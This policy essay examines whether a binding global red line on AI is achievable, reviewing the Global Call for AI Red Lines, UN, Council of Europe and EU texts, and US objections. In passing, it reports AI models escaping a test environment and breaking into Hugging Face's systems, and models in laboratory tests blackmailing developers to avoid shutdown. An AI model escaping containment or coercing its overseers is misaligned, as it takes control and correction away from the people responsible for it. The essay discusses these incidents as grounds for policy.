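# Whether a Binding Global Red Line on AI Is Achievable, and Why None Existed by 2025

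## What a global red line on AI is, and what limits existed by the end of 2025

A global red line on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a prohibition on some use or behaviour of AI that binds every state able to cross it. Diplomats have long used "red line" for an act that a government will not tolerate, but the term has a more exact sense in AI governance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began on 22 September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It asks governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

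No binding global red line on AI existed at the end of 2025, and governments disagreed about whether to seek one. Two days after the campaign's launch, the UN Security Council debated AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". That phrase describes international bodies with authority over AI, which differ from a treaty that states enforce themselves. Much of the argument is about whether such a treaty is possible without such bodies.

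A prohibition applies regardless of precautions, so a rule that lets a company release a powerful model once it has passed certain tests is ordinary regulation rather than a red line. "Binding" means that a state that breaks the rule violates international law. A government that goes back on a declaration or a pledge may be embarrassed, but it has violated no legal duty.

A red line is global if every state that could cross it accepts it, even if some of the 193 members of the United Nations do not. Which states those are depends on the line. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would need the agreement of the nine states that have them. Only a few countries can build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and a limit on it would be worth little without the United States and China. Almost any government could run a mass surveillance programme,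 so a ban on those would need nearly every state.

### Uses and behaviours

A use red line restricts what people or states do with AI. The usual example is a ban on giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. A behaviour red line restricts what an AI system itself does or can do, such as copying itself to other computers without authorisation.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by supporters of the campaign on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses surveillance of public places to illustrate the difference between use and behaviour red lines. Under a use red line, the software may be able to track people through the streets, but deploying it for that purpose is prohibited. Under a behaviour red line, the developer must build the system so that it will not do this for anyone, including a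 user who only wants to monitor the street for security and a user who tries to trick the system past its safeguards.

Use red lines and behaviour red lines therefore place the burden on different people at different times. A use red line works like most criminal law, in which a person who does something forbidden is held responsible afterwards. Under the post's proposal, behaviour red lines would work like the licensing of nuclear power stations, where the operator has to show before start-up that an accident is extremely unlikely. The reason given is that no fine or prison sentence can deter or repair an irreversible loss of control over an AI system.

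The distinction also changes what a state promises in a treaty. A ban on AI launch authority commits a government to limits on its own armed forces, while a ban on self-replicating systems mostly commits it to policing the companies and laboratories on its territory.

In practice, the boundary between AI behaviour and human conduct is unclear. Under behaviour, the organisers of the Global Call include a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure, although it is people who release agents. They also include a ban on developing systems *capable* of replicating themselves without permission, which a developer could break before any system had copied itself. They offer these only as examples, endorse none of them, and leave the wording to talks between scientists and diplomats.

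### How a rule comes to bind states

The world has no legislature, and each state has sovereignty, the legal right to govern itself free of rules it has not accepted. The United Nations Charter rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members. States therefore usually create binding rules by treaty. Governments negotiate and sign a text, then each decides at home whether to ratify it, which means formally taking on its duties. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it, and it binds only those states, so a country that dislikes the terms can stay out.

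UN Security Council decisions need no ratification because every UN member agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry them out. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII, which lets it order measures such as sanctions once it has determined that something threatens international peace, or military action if sanctions would not be enough. In *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing for the London institute Chatham House, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) add that such decisions override a state's other international obligations.

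Only fifteen states sit on the Council, however. A decision of this kind needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. Because the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, both hold this veto, the Council could extend a limit they had already accepted to all other states, but it could not impose one on either of them.

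The UN Security Council has laid down general duties this way before, though rarely. The best-known case is *Resolution 1540*, which it adopted unanimously under Chapter VII on 28 April 2004 because it was worried that terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution bars all states from supporting any non-state actor that tries to get such weapons. States must pass and enforce laws that forbid private persons to make, acquire, transport or use them, or to help or finance anyone who does. They must also guard the relevant materials and control their export. The Council set up a committee of all its members to follow progress and called on states to submit a first report within six months.

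This resolution was unusually general. Nearly all earlier Chapter VII decisions had dealt with a particular conflict or a particular government's conduct. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst count only one other "legislative" resolution, number 1373 of 2001, which the Council adopted against terrorism in general soon after the attacks of 11 September. They write that the United States and the United Kingdom discussed early drafts between themselves and then brought in the other three permanent members. The draft went to the rest of the Council only after those five had agreed, and then to an open meeting where more than thirty other states commented. The process took several months, whereas a treaty can take years.

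India objected that the Council was acquiring powers to legislate for the whole international community, and asked who would monitor the monitors. Pakistan feared that Chapter VII might be used to justify force. The British delegate answered that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Several speakers would have preferred a treaty but recognised that one might come too late.

Parts of this would apply fairly well to AI. The resolution defines a non-state actor as any person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read that definition as broad enough to include ordinary commercial enterprises. Companies build most frontier AI, and a comparable resolution could require every state to prohibit its companies from carrying out some dangerous act.

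Security Council resolution 1540 did not take any weapons away from the Council's permanent members. Its prohibitions apply to private actors, and paragraph 5 leaves states' rights and duties under the existing weapons treaties unchanged. The resolution closed a gap in a body of treaty law that states had built over decades, and no comparable body of law existed for AI.

The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, cannot make binding rules of this kind. Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter allow it to discuss almost anything, including disarmament, and to "make recommendations", which are not binding even if every state votes for them. The Assembly does decide some internal UN matters, such as approving the budget and creating subsidiary bodies, so it can set up a panel of experts by resolution. It can also invite states to start negotiating a treaty, which is how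 some treaties begin.

International law also imposes general duties through custom, which arises from long and consistent practice that states regard as legally required. AI is so new that there has been little such practice.

### Limits in place at the end of 2025

The Global Call's organisers argue that governments could build on existing texts that, in their view, already contain red lines. These include a UNESCO recommendation, a Council of Europe treaty, the European Union's AI Act, an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents, and pledges that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. The table adds two UN General Assembly resolutions and shows which of the texts prohibit something, which bind states, and which are global.

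| Limit | Does it prohibit anything? | Is it binding? | Is it global? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Yes, in words: AI "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance | No | Nearly: 193 member states, but the United States was outside UNESCO at the time |
| General Assembly resolution of March 2024 | In general terms: states should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | No | Yes |
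| General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | No: it creates an expert panel and a forum for discussion | No | Yes, for non-military AI |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | No: parties only assess whether bans are needed | In design, yes; not in force at the end of 2025 | No: 18 signatories, China not among them |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (2024) | Yes: several uses, including social scoring | Yes, inside the EU | No |
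| US-China statement on nuclear weapons (November 2024) | In substance: humans keep control of the decision to use them | No | No: two of nine nuclear-armed states |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Conditionally: each company sets its own thresholds | No | No: 20 organisations, none of them a state |

UNESCO's members came closest to a worldwide statement of a red line. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes their central statement that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their conduct or character in a way that affects how they fare elsewhere. The members also wrote that a human being must always bear final responsibility, and that no AI should ever have legal personality.

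This wording is strong but not legally binding. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reported that states apply the text on a "voluntary" basis. The members that agreed to it included countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance, and their ability to vote for the sentence and carry on suggests it has little force. According to the preamble of UNESCO's text, the members had asked for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation" in November 2019, two years before they agreed on its contents.

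An advantage of non-binding texts is that states will put more into them. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), welcomed the passages on mass surveillance as language it was "sorely missing" in the draft of the EU's AI Act, which would be binding. The often-repeated figure of 193 states does not include the United States, which had left UNESCO some years before and, PBS reported, returned only in July 2023, as the 194th member.

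The United States drafted the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024, which more than 120 states co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* quotes the passage that most resembles a prohibition, in which the Assembly called on states and others "to refrain from or cease" using AI systems that nobody could operate without breaking international human rights law, or that put people's rights at undue risk. Even if it were binding, this passage would add little, because states already have duties under human rights law. It also names no particular system or use, so each government would decide for itself whether the passage applies to anything it does.

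In August 2025 the UN General Assembly moved from stating principles to creating institutions, approving by consensus a resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. Caroli and Mande, in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, trace the resolution to September 2024, when a UN advisory body proposed the dialogue and a panel similar to the existing bodies on climate change and atomic radiation. Member states committed to both at a summit that month, and Spain and Costa Rica then led many months of negotiations.

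The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all states a place to discuss how to govern it, with sessions in 2026 and 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and the resolution excludes military AI, including autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) and the use of AI in nuclear command. States had been negotiating and voting on those subjects elsewhere in the UN, but had not yet agreed on a treaty. A CSIS analysis describes the resolution as a "minimum common denominator" compromise. It prohibits nothing, and states do not seem to have tried to include any prohibitions.

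In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature what people often describe as the first binding international treaty on AI. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) does place binding duties on its parties, and each must report to a conference within two years of joining, but it contains no prohibition. The closest provision is Article 16, under which each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that carries out the assessment and decides against any ban has done everything the article requires. The OECD post therefore overstates the convention's reach when it says that it "includes a moratorium".

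The exemptions in Article 3 are wide. A party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, provided these respect international law and its own democratic institutions. National defence is outside the scope, as is research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The research exemption has had less attention than the security one, but it would matter a good deal for red lines on AI behaviour, because a laboratory that trained a system able to copy itself and kept it in-house might well fall outside the treaty.

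The convention's rules are looser for companies than for governments. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway declared that it would apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine chose other measures.

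Lawyers have criticised both features. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption" and argues that unclear drafting about scope is more serious because the private sector develops so much AI. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the drafters lowered the level of protection as the talks went on.

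At the end of 2025, the convention was not yet legally binding on any signatory. It enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, as Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty* explains. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the 18th signatory on 9 December 2025, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no ratifications before 2026. The United States had signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but had not ratified it. China and Russia had not signed.

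Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is legally binding. It bans, among other things, subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and certain uses of real-time biometric identification, such as face recognition in public. All of these are use red lines. An American or Chinese company that sells AI in the EU has to respect them there, but they don't apply to what it does at home or to what other governments do to their own citizens. The Act also exempts military and national security uses.

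Other jurisdictions had bans or were preparing them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* mentions bills and laws in Texas, New York and California, a Brazilian bill that would forbid social scoring and autonomous weapons, and Chinese rules that require providers to show that their models will not produce prohibited content. Even if parallel national laws covered nearly the whole world, they would differ from a global red line in a way that matters to rivals, because no state would owe the ban to any other and each could repeal its own law whenever it liked.

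In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in a short statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the only item in the table in which the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, addressed a specific military danger to each other. But the statement was political, with no treaty text, no ratification and no provision for either side to check on the other. The organisers of the Global Call suggest a broader ban that would also cover other critical decisions in nuclear command and control, so they overstate what the statement contained when they describe the ban as a principle that the two countries have "already agreed". The other seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia, were not part of the statement.

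The Seoul commitments are the closest thing in the table to behaviour red lines. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, technology companies promised to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Twenty organisations have signed, and several now publish frameworks containing such thresholds. For example, OpenAI writes that if a model reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

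This commitment is close to what the campaign wants because it concerns what a system can do and could apply before release. But each company sets its own limit and can change it. The words "unless adequately mitigated" make the prohibition conditional, and the company judges whether it has met the condition. A company also cannot take on a duty between states. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement about identifying risk thresholds, but that was also a statement of intent.

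### Older treaties that apply whether or not anyone uses AI

Some of the worst things a person could do with AI were already illegal under international law, because the law forbids the act regardless of the tools used. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its parties from developing or producing biological weapons, so a government whose scientists used an AI model to design a pathogen for use as a weapon would put its country in breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons and, unlike the biological treaty, has an organisation to verify compliance, based in The Hague. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to pass national laws extending the prohibition to private persons. The law of armed conflict governs attacks on civilians regardless of what software picked the target.

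How much an AI red line would add to the existing weapons treaties depends on the danger. Governments and terrorist groups are already prohibited from making a plague, and the difficulty is enforcement. The treaties are much less useful if a company, with no hostile purpose, releases a model that would help a stranger make one. They were not written with such a product in mind, and they don't specify how helpful a general-purpose system may be before its release becomes unlawful. One of the Global Call's suggested red lines, on deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction, would fill that gap. No older treaty covers an AI system that copies itself or that its operators can no longer switch off.

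### What was missing, and whether 2026 supplied it

No row of the table has three clear yeses. Generally, the more states a text covered, the less it required of them. Nearly every government agreed to the UNESCO and General Assembly texts, but these had no legal force. Prohibitions were legally binding only within the EU. The one treaty open to countries around the world contained no prohibition and had not entered into force.

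The texts also placed no duty on states concerning how AI systems behave, as distinct from how people use them, so company policies were almost the only limits on self-replication or loss of control. No text gave an outside body the power to check whether a state was keeping its commitments or what the companies on its territory were doing.

By early December 2026 this had changed only slightly. The EU ratified the Council of Europe convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21. As of late October, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no other ratification and no date for entry into force. The convention needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, since the EU is not one. It would not prohibit anything even once in force. The United States was also about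 to leave UNESCO again, with its withdrawal taking effect at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

The organisers of the Global Call say that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails on AI when they met in 2026, but report no agreement. No binding global limit on AI was in force on 24 November 2026, when Euronews published *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), five weeks before the campaign's deadline. The campaign's plan for the end of 2026 was more modest than its headline demand. It sought either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to open talks on a treaty.

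## The case that states can agree on binding prohibitions

The best-known case for a binding agreement comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its organisers are the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the campaign at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent signatories and 70 organisations, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates. By mid-2026 the totals had passed 300 signatories and 90 organisations.

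The signatories include former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban. Some work for companies that a ban would restrict, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Several are Chinese, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both at Tsinghua University, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. It would be hard to dismiss the project as purely Western or activist. But no government signed, and the heads of state and ministers on the list have all left office, though a few signatories are sitting legislators.

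The signatories ask governments for an international agreement on red lines that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Their request does not specify the agreement's legal form. The organisers make clear in their launch release that they want binding rules, but *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, written by supporters, describes the goal as a "political agreement", which need not be binding.

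### The argument

The organisers argue that some harms from AI would cross borders and could not be undone, so no state can protect itself alone. Even rivals want to avoid such harms, so a ban on them is the least that states could agree on. Company promises are no substitute for a ban, and the longer governments wait, the less they will be able to do.

An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody can switch off, would not stop at the border of the country where it started, so the organisers conclude that even the strictest national laws cannot be enough. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the call, adds that people have sometimes learned from painful experience that powerful technologies can be dangerous as well as useful, but that with AI they may not get a chance to learn from their mistakes.

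This argument is convincing for pandemics and loss of control, but it does not cover every example on the campaign's list. A government that uses AI for social scoring mainly harms its own people, and it could stop. There may be good human rights reasons to ban the practice, but a government that favors it would not sign a ban out of fear of a shared disaster.

The organisers cite a 2024 meeting in Beijing as evidence that rivals share an interest. Leading Chinese and Western scientists there called for limits on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, reports in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, his series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that the group classified politicians' statements from nearly 200,000 public documents, covering 19 countries and international organisations. About 40% of the statements expressed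 concern and 20% optimism. Loss of control was the fourth most discussed risk, and politicians raised it in both the United States and China. International cooperation came up most in China, Britain, France and the Netherlands, and much less in the United States, so concern seems to be more widely shared than interest in a joint response.

Government policy is somewhat better evidence than speeches. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) summarises a study by the Strategic Foresight Group, which found that the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil and others were adopting complementary approaches to the most extreme risks. However, these approaches are safeguards rather than prohibitions, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting incidents. The study itself proposes a global compact on minimum safeguards, without a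 central regulator.

The organisers call red lines the "lowest common denominator" because states would only have to agree on a few outcomes that none of them wants, not on what AI is for, who should profit from it or what values it should have. On this view, states would also give up little by accepting a ban. At a UN side event in September 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre responded to the worry that red lines would stop innovation by saying that "unbridled" development is not the same as progress, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. Supporters add that a disaster could set the technology back for generations.

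How burdensome a ban would be depends on who has to prove what. The OECD post proposes that developers prove before release that their systems will not cross a line, but acknowledges that for many current systems based on large language models they "probably" cannot. Under that rule, a ban on helping people make biological weapons could keep existing products off the market until someone found a way to prove them safe. Even governments that support banning such help might well reject that requirement.

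*Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the organisers' launch post on LessWrong, says that with only company promises, nothing stops Meta, xAI or anyone else from setting thresholds too high or setting none, which puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. A treaty would also stop companies from moving to whichever country had the loosest rules.

Events in 2026 gave some support to this part of the argument. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment, and in August it paused part of its frontier training. Segerie complained that Anthropic had not announced a pause, but accepted that the company's safety policy did not strictly require one. Others on the forum suspected that OpenAI had given up very little by pausing. Outsiders had no good way to check this, and neither company had any obligation to the other.

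The organisers also cite, as a sign of momentum, Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The refusal also illustrates their complaint about voluntary limits, since it does not bind Anthropic's competitors.

Finally, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites a 2024 forecast in which the median expert expected AI to be able to copy itself across the internet by 2027. Once a system can hide its aims or secure its own survival, it may be too late to intervene.

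Delay could, however, make governments more willing to agree, because more incidents might occur in the meantime. One reader of the launch post observed that governments agreed to ban chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after seeing what they could do, whereas on AI they would have to act largely on predictions. The organisers answer that the incident that persuades governments might itself be irreversible, and Segerie has argued that even a smaller incident leads to regulation only if somebody is ready to make use of it.

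### The appeals by Bengio and Türk

Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, took the campaign for red lines to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he warned members that a few companies or countries could gain too much power, that criminals and terrorists could misuse AI, and that people could lose control of it. He said scientists do not know how to build AI that will reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. He asked governments to plan for loss of control even if its probability is small, and mentioned the roughly 200 people who had backed red lines that week.

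In the speech, Bengio also argued that because countries may not trust each other, an agreement has to be verifiable, which requires new technology, as it did for nuclear weapons. He warned states not to cede their sovereignty to AI companies or to the models they deploy. A government that cannot control what companies do with a dangerous technology has lost some of its power to decide, so sovereignty, which opponents of global rules usually invoke against treaties, can also be a reason to support them.

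Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 where the action on AI governance was. In the speech, published as *HRC63* (2026), he said that delay benefits only the big technology companies, "their owners and enablers". At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

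By then Türk could cite behaviour that had occurred. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is too powerful. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, connects the first example to the OpenAI escape in July, when a model reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The blackmail had appeared in published tests from more than one laboratory.

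An agreement among the countries Türk chose, the AI hosts and suppliers, would involve far fewer governments than a treaty open to the whole UN, and it would include the ones whose consent matters most for frontier AI. But neither Türk nor Bengio speaks for a government, and neither proposed the wording of a prohibition.

### The proposed treaty and the route to it

The organisers want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a way to audit compliance, and an independent oversight body set up by the member states. National governments would do most of the enforcement. Each would turn the treaty into national law and create a regulator to license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write common auditing standards and check systems from any company or country.

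Segerie has suggested leaving the exact thresholds out of the treaty and having a technical body set them and revise them as the science changes. This would keep the treaty from going out of date, but also give that body a large say in what is forbidden. Governments that dislike centralised global governance would probably object to this more than to the audits.

The organisers proposed several steps for 2026, though they had no authority over the bodies involved. A group of willing countries, perhaps drawn from those already working on AI through the G7, would put red lines on the agendas of the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The UN's new Scientific Panel would publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. States could endorse a first set at the AI summit in India in February, building on the commitments companies made in Seoul. The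 Global Dialogue in Geneva in July could consult widely and include a list of red lines in its outcome document. Treaty talks would follow.

### What the workshops agreed on

In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and talked with diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six risk areas came up every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
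- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They say that these areas surfaced "independently" at each workshop, and see in this a potential convergence on what counts as unacceptable.

"Independently" is too strong, because the campaign's organisers ran or helped to run the meetings, and people who accepted an invitation to discuss red lines were presumably more sympathetic to them than most. AI Safety Connect, an event series on AI risk, advertised one red-lines workshop as building on the Global Call, with two of the call's lead organisers among the speakers. Many participants had probably already read the call. Its examples at launch already covered weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and its text warned of large-scale manipulation of people, including children.

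The best-documented workshop, held in London in December 2025, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, UNESCO and frontier AI companies. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), they also discussed AI control of critical infrastructure and threats to human rights and justice, which are outside the campaign's six areas. The specific red lines had "notable support" but not full consensus.

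Even when participants agreed on an area of risk, they disagreed about what to prohibit. On loss of control, they discussed an outright ban on systems that update themselves in real time, but some pointed out that companies already use AI to improve AI, so any limit would look arbitrary. On children's safety, some wanted strict bans, while others feared these would violate children's freedom of expression.

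The London participants themselves broadly agreed that governments would probably avoid binding international limits for now, and that smaller steps, such as model laws and conditions on public procurement, had a better chance. Several preferred to apply existing weapons treaties to AI rather than negotiate new ones that might be weaker. They regarded coordination between the United States and China as a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control.

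The workshops are fairly weak evidence of what governments would accept, because experts can support a ban without giving anything up, but governments have to consider their armies, companies and rivals. The organisers list representatives from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, but none from the American or Chinese government. The Strategic Foresight Group's study, which started from official policies, identified four of the same six areas: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. This overlap makes the four areas reasonable subjects for negotiation, but it does not show whether governments would accept a prohibition on any of them.

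### The objection that the call names no line

Soon after the launch, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was glad on the whole that the project existed, but that "none of these lines seem very red to me". He argued that everyone would like a clear limit on AI and that the difficult question is where to put it. He cited the UN Secretary-General's statement that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Current systems already give a little help with biological weapons, so AI had already crossed that line, and Habryka asked whether the Secretary-General therefore wanted to ban all AI development immediately.

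Segerie replied that this was not one of the campaign's own proposals, and that the call was broad on purpose because the exact wording had to come from negotiations. He said that putting a specific red line in the statement would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure about the wording, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good. The organisers also left out the word "extinction", because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed a statement that included it.

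Leaving out a specific red line makes sense as a campaign tactic, and governments often agree to negotiate before they agree on a text. But it weakens the claim that agreement is within reach. If a specific line would have prevented agreement on a nonbinding statement, governments are unlikely to find it easy to put one in a treaty.

Segerie also argued that a threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still work. Safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants set a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe. Regulators could have added or removed a zero, but what matters is that there is a limit. He offered some more precise candidates for AI, including one from OpenAI's safety framework. If AI speeds up research so much that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts several months, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.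 This is much closer to something a treaty could use, though it is a company's rule and is conditional.

Other campaigners have been more specific about what a treaty should cover. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome called for a ban on the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Negotiators would still have to define "reckless".

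Segerie accepted that the next step was to push for concrete red lines, and that negotiating them could be painful. He had just run a workshop to rank some candidate red lines. In mid-2026, after the six workshops, the campaign still didn't endorse any specific one.

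## The United States' case against centralised global governance

Two days after the Global Call launched, the American government told the UN Security Council why it objected to global rules on AI. No limit on frontier AI could be global without American consent, so it matters which kinds of agreement those objections rule out.

### The debate of 24 September 2025

South Korea convened the debate as the main event of its month in the Council's rotating presidency, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired it. It was the Council's third formal meeting on AI, according to *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's work. Britain held the first in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

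An open debate lets other states speak as well as the Council's fifteen members. The United Nations described this one as a platform for states to exchange views, and South Korea's concept note included discussion questions, such as how the Council could help ensure that states apply AI in line with international law. The Council can bind every UN member, as it did with Resolution 1540, but it had no binding text before it that day, so the speech by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was not a veto.

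Security Council Report found that members disagreed on how far the Council should deal with AI. Some thought it had to keep up with technology to prevent threats to peace, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums. On 31 December, four of the fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and security, but it does not commit the Council to anything. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses the statement.

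But Kratsios did have real proposals to oppose. Secretary-General António Guterres had opened the meeting by asking for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a legally binding ban, by 2026, on autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

The best-known sentence of Kratsios's reply exists in two versions. In the official record, he says the United States "totally" rejects all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United Nations' online transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, has "centralized control in global governance". A United Nations press summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, has the same wording but notes that it is not an official record.

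If Kratsios had said "in", he would have objected only to central control and might have accepted a looser form of global governance. With "and", he rejected both. His later speeches fit the official version.

### Kratsios's arguments

The speech lasted less than five minutes, according to *Kratsios On AI*, an admiring commentary from the Lexington Institute. Kratsios briefly made at least four separate arguments in it, and the fuller versions below include reasoning that a defender of his position could supply.

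He argued first that authority over AI belongs to nations. He said that a good future would come from free citizens, prudent statesmen who cooperate and the "independence and sovereignty of nations", not from bureaucratic management. People in different countries may reasonably disagree about how much risk from AI to accept in exchange for new medicines or faster growth. Voters can remove a government that decides badly but not the staff of an international agency, and many of the governments that would supervise such an agency do not answer to voters.

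He next claimed that broad overregulation "stifles innovation" and encourages centralisation. A large company can afford the lawyers and safety testers that a complicated rule requires, and a small one often cannot, so regulation meant to restrain powerful companies may leave them with fewer competitors. A worldwide rule would also prevent countries from trying different rules, comparing the results and copying whatever works, and a treaty is harder to amend than a national law.

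An incident in 2026 gave this argument some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, later told the Security Council that the company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. No treaty had imposed the American restrictions, but a badly drafted ban on AI that can carry out cyberattacks could hamper defenders in the same way.

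The strength of the innovation argument depends on the red line. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would cost the software industry almost nothing. The argument is much stronger against behaviour red lines that require developers to prove a system safe before release, because supporters concede that many current systems would probably fail. Although framed as a prohibition, such a rule would work as a broad licensing system.

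Kratsios also warned that overregulation increases the danger that people will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". Earlier in the speech, he said that improper use of AI can reinforce "systems of political control and social engineering". To enforce a worldwide limit on frontier AI, an authority would have to know who was training which systems and be able to stop them. Those powers would be valuable to anyone who wanted to control what people learn from AI or whom it is used to watch. If a global body abused them, people could not escape by moving to another country, as they can when a national government does.

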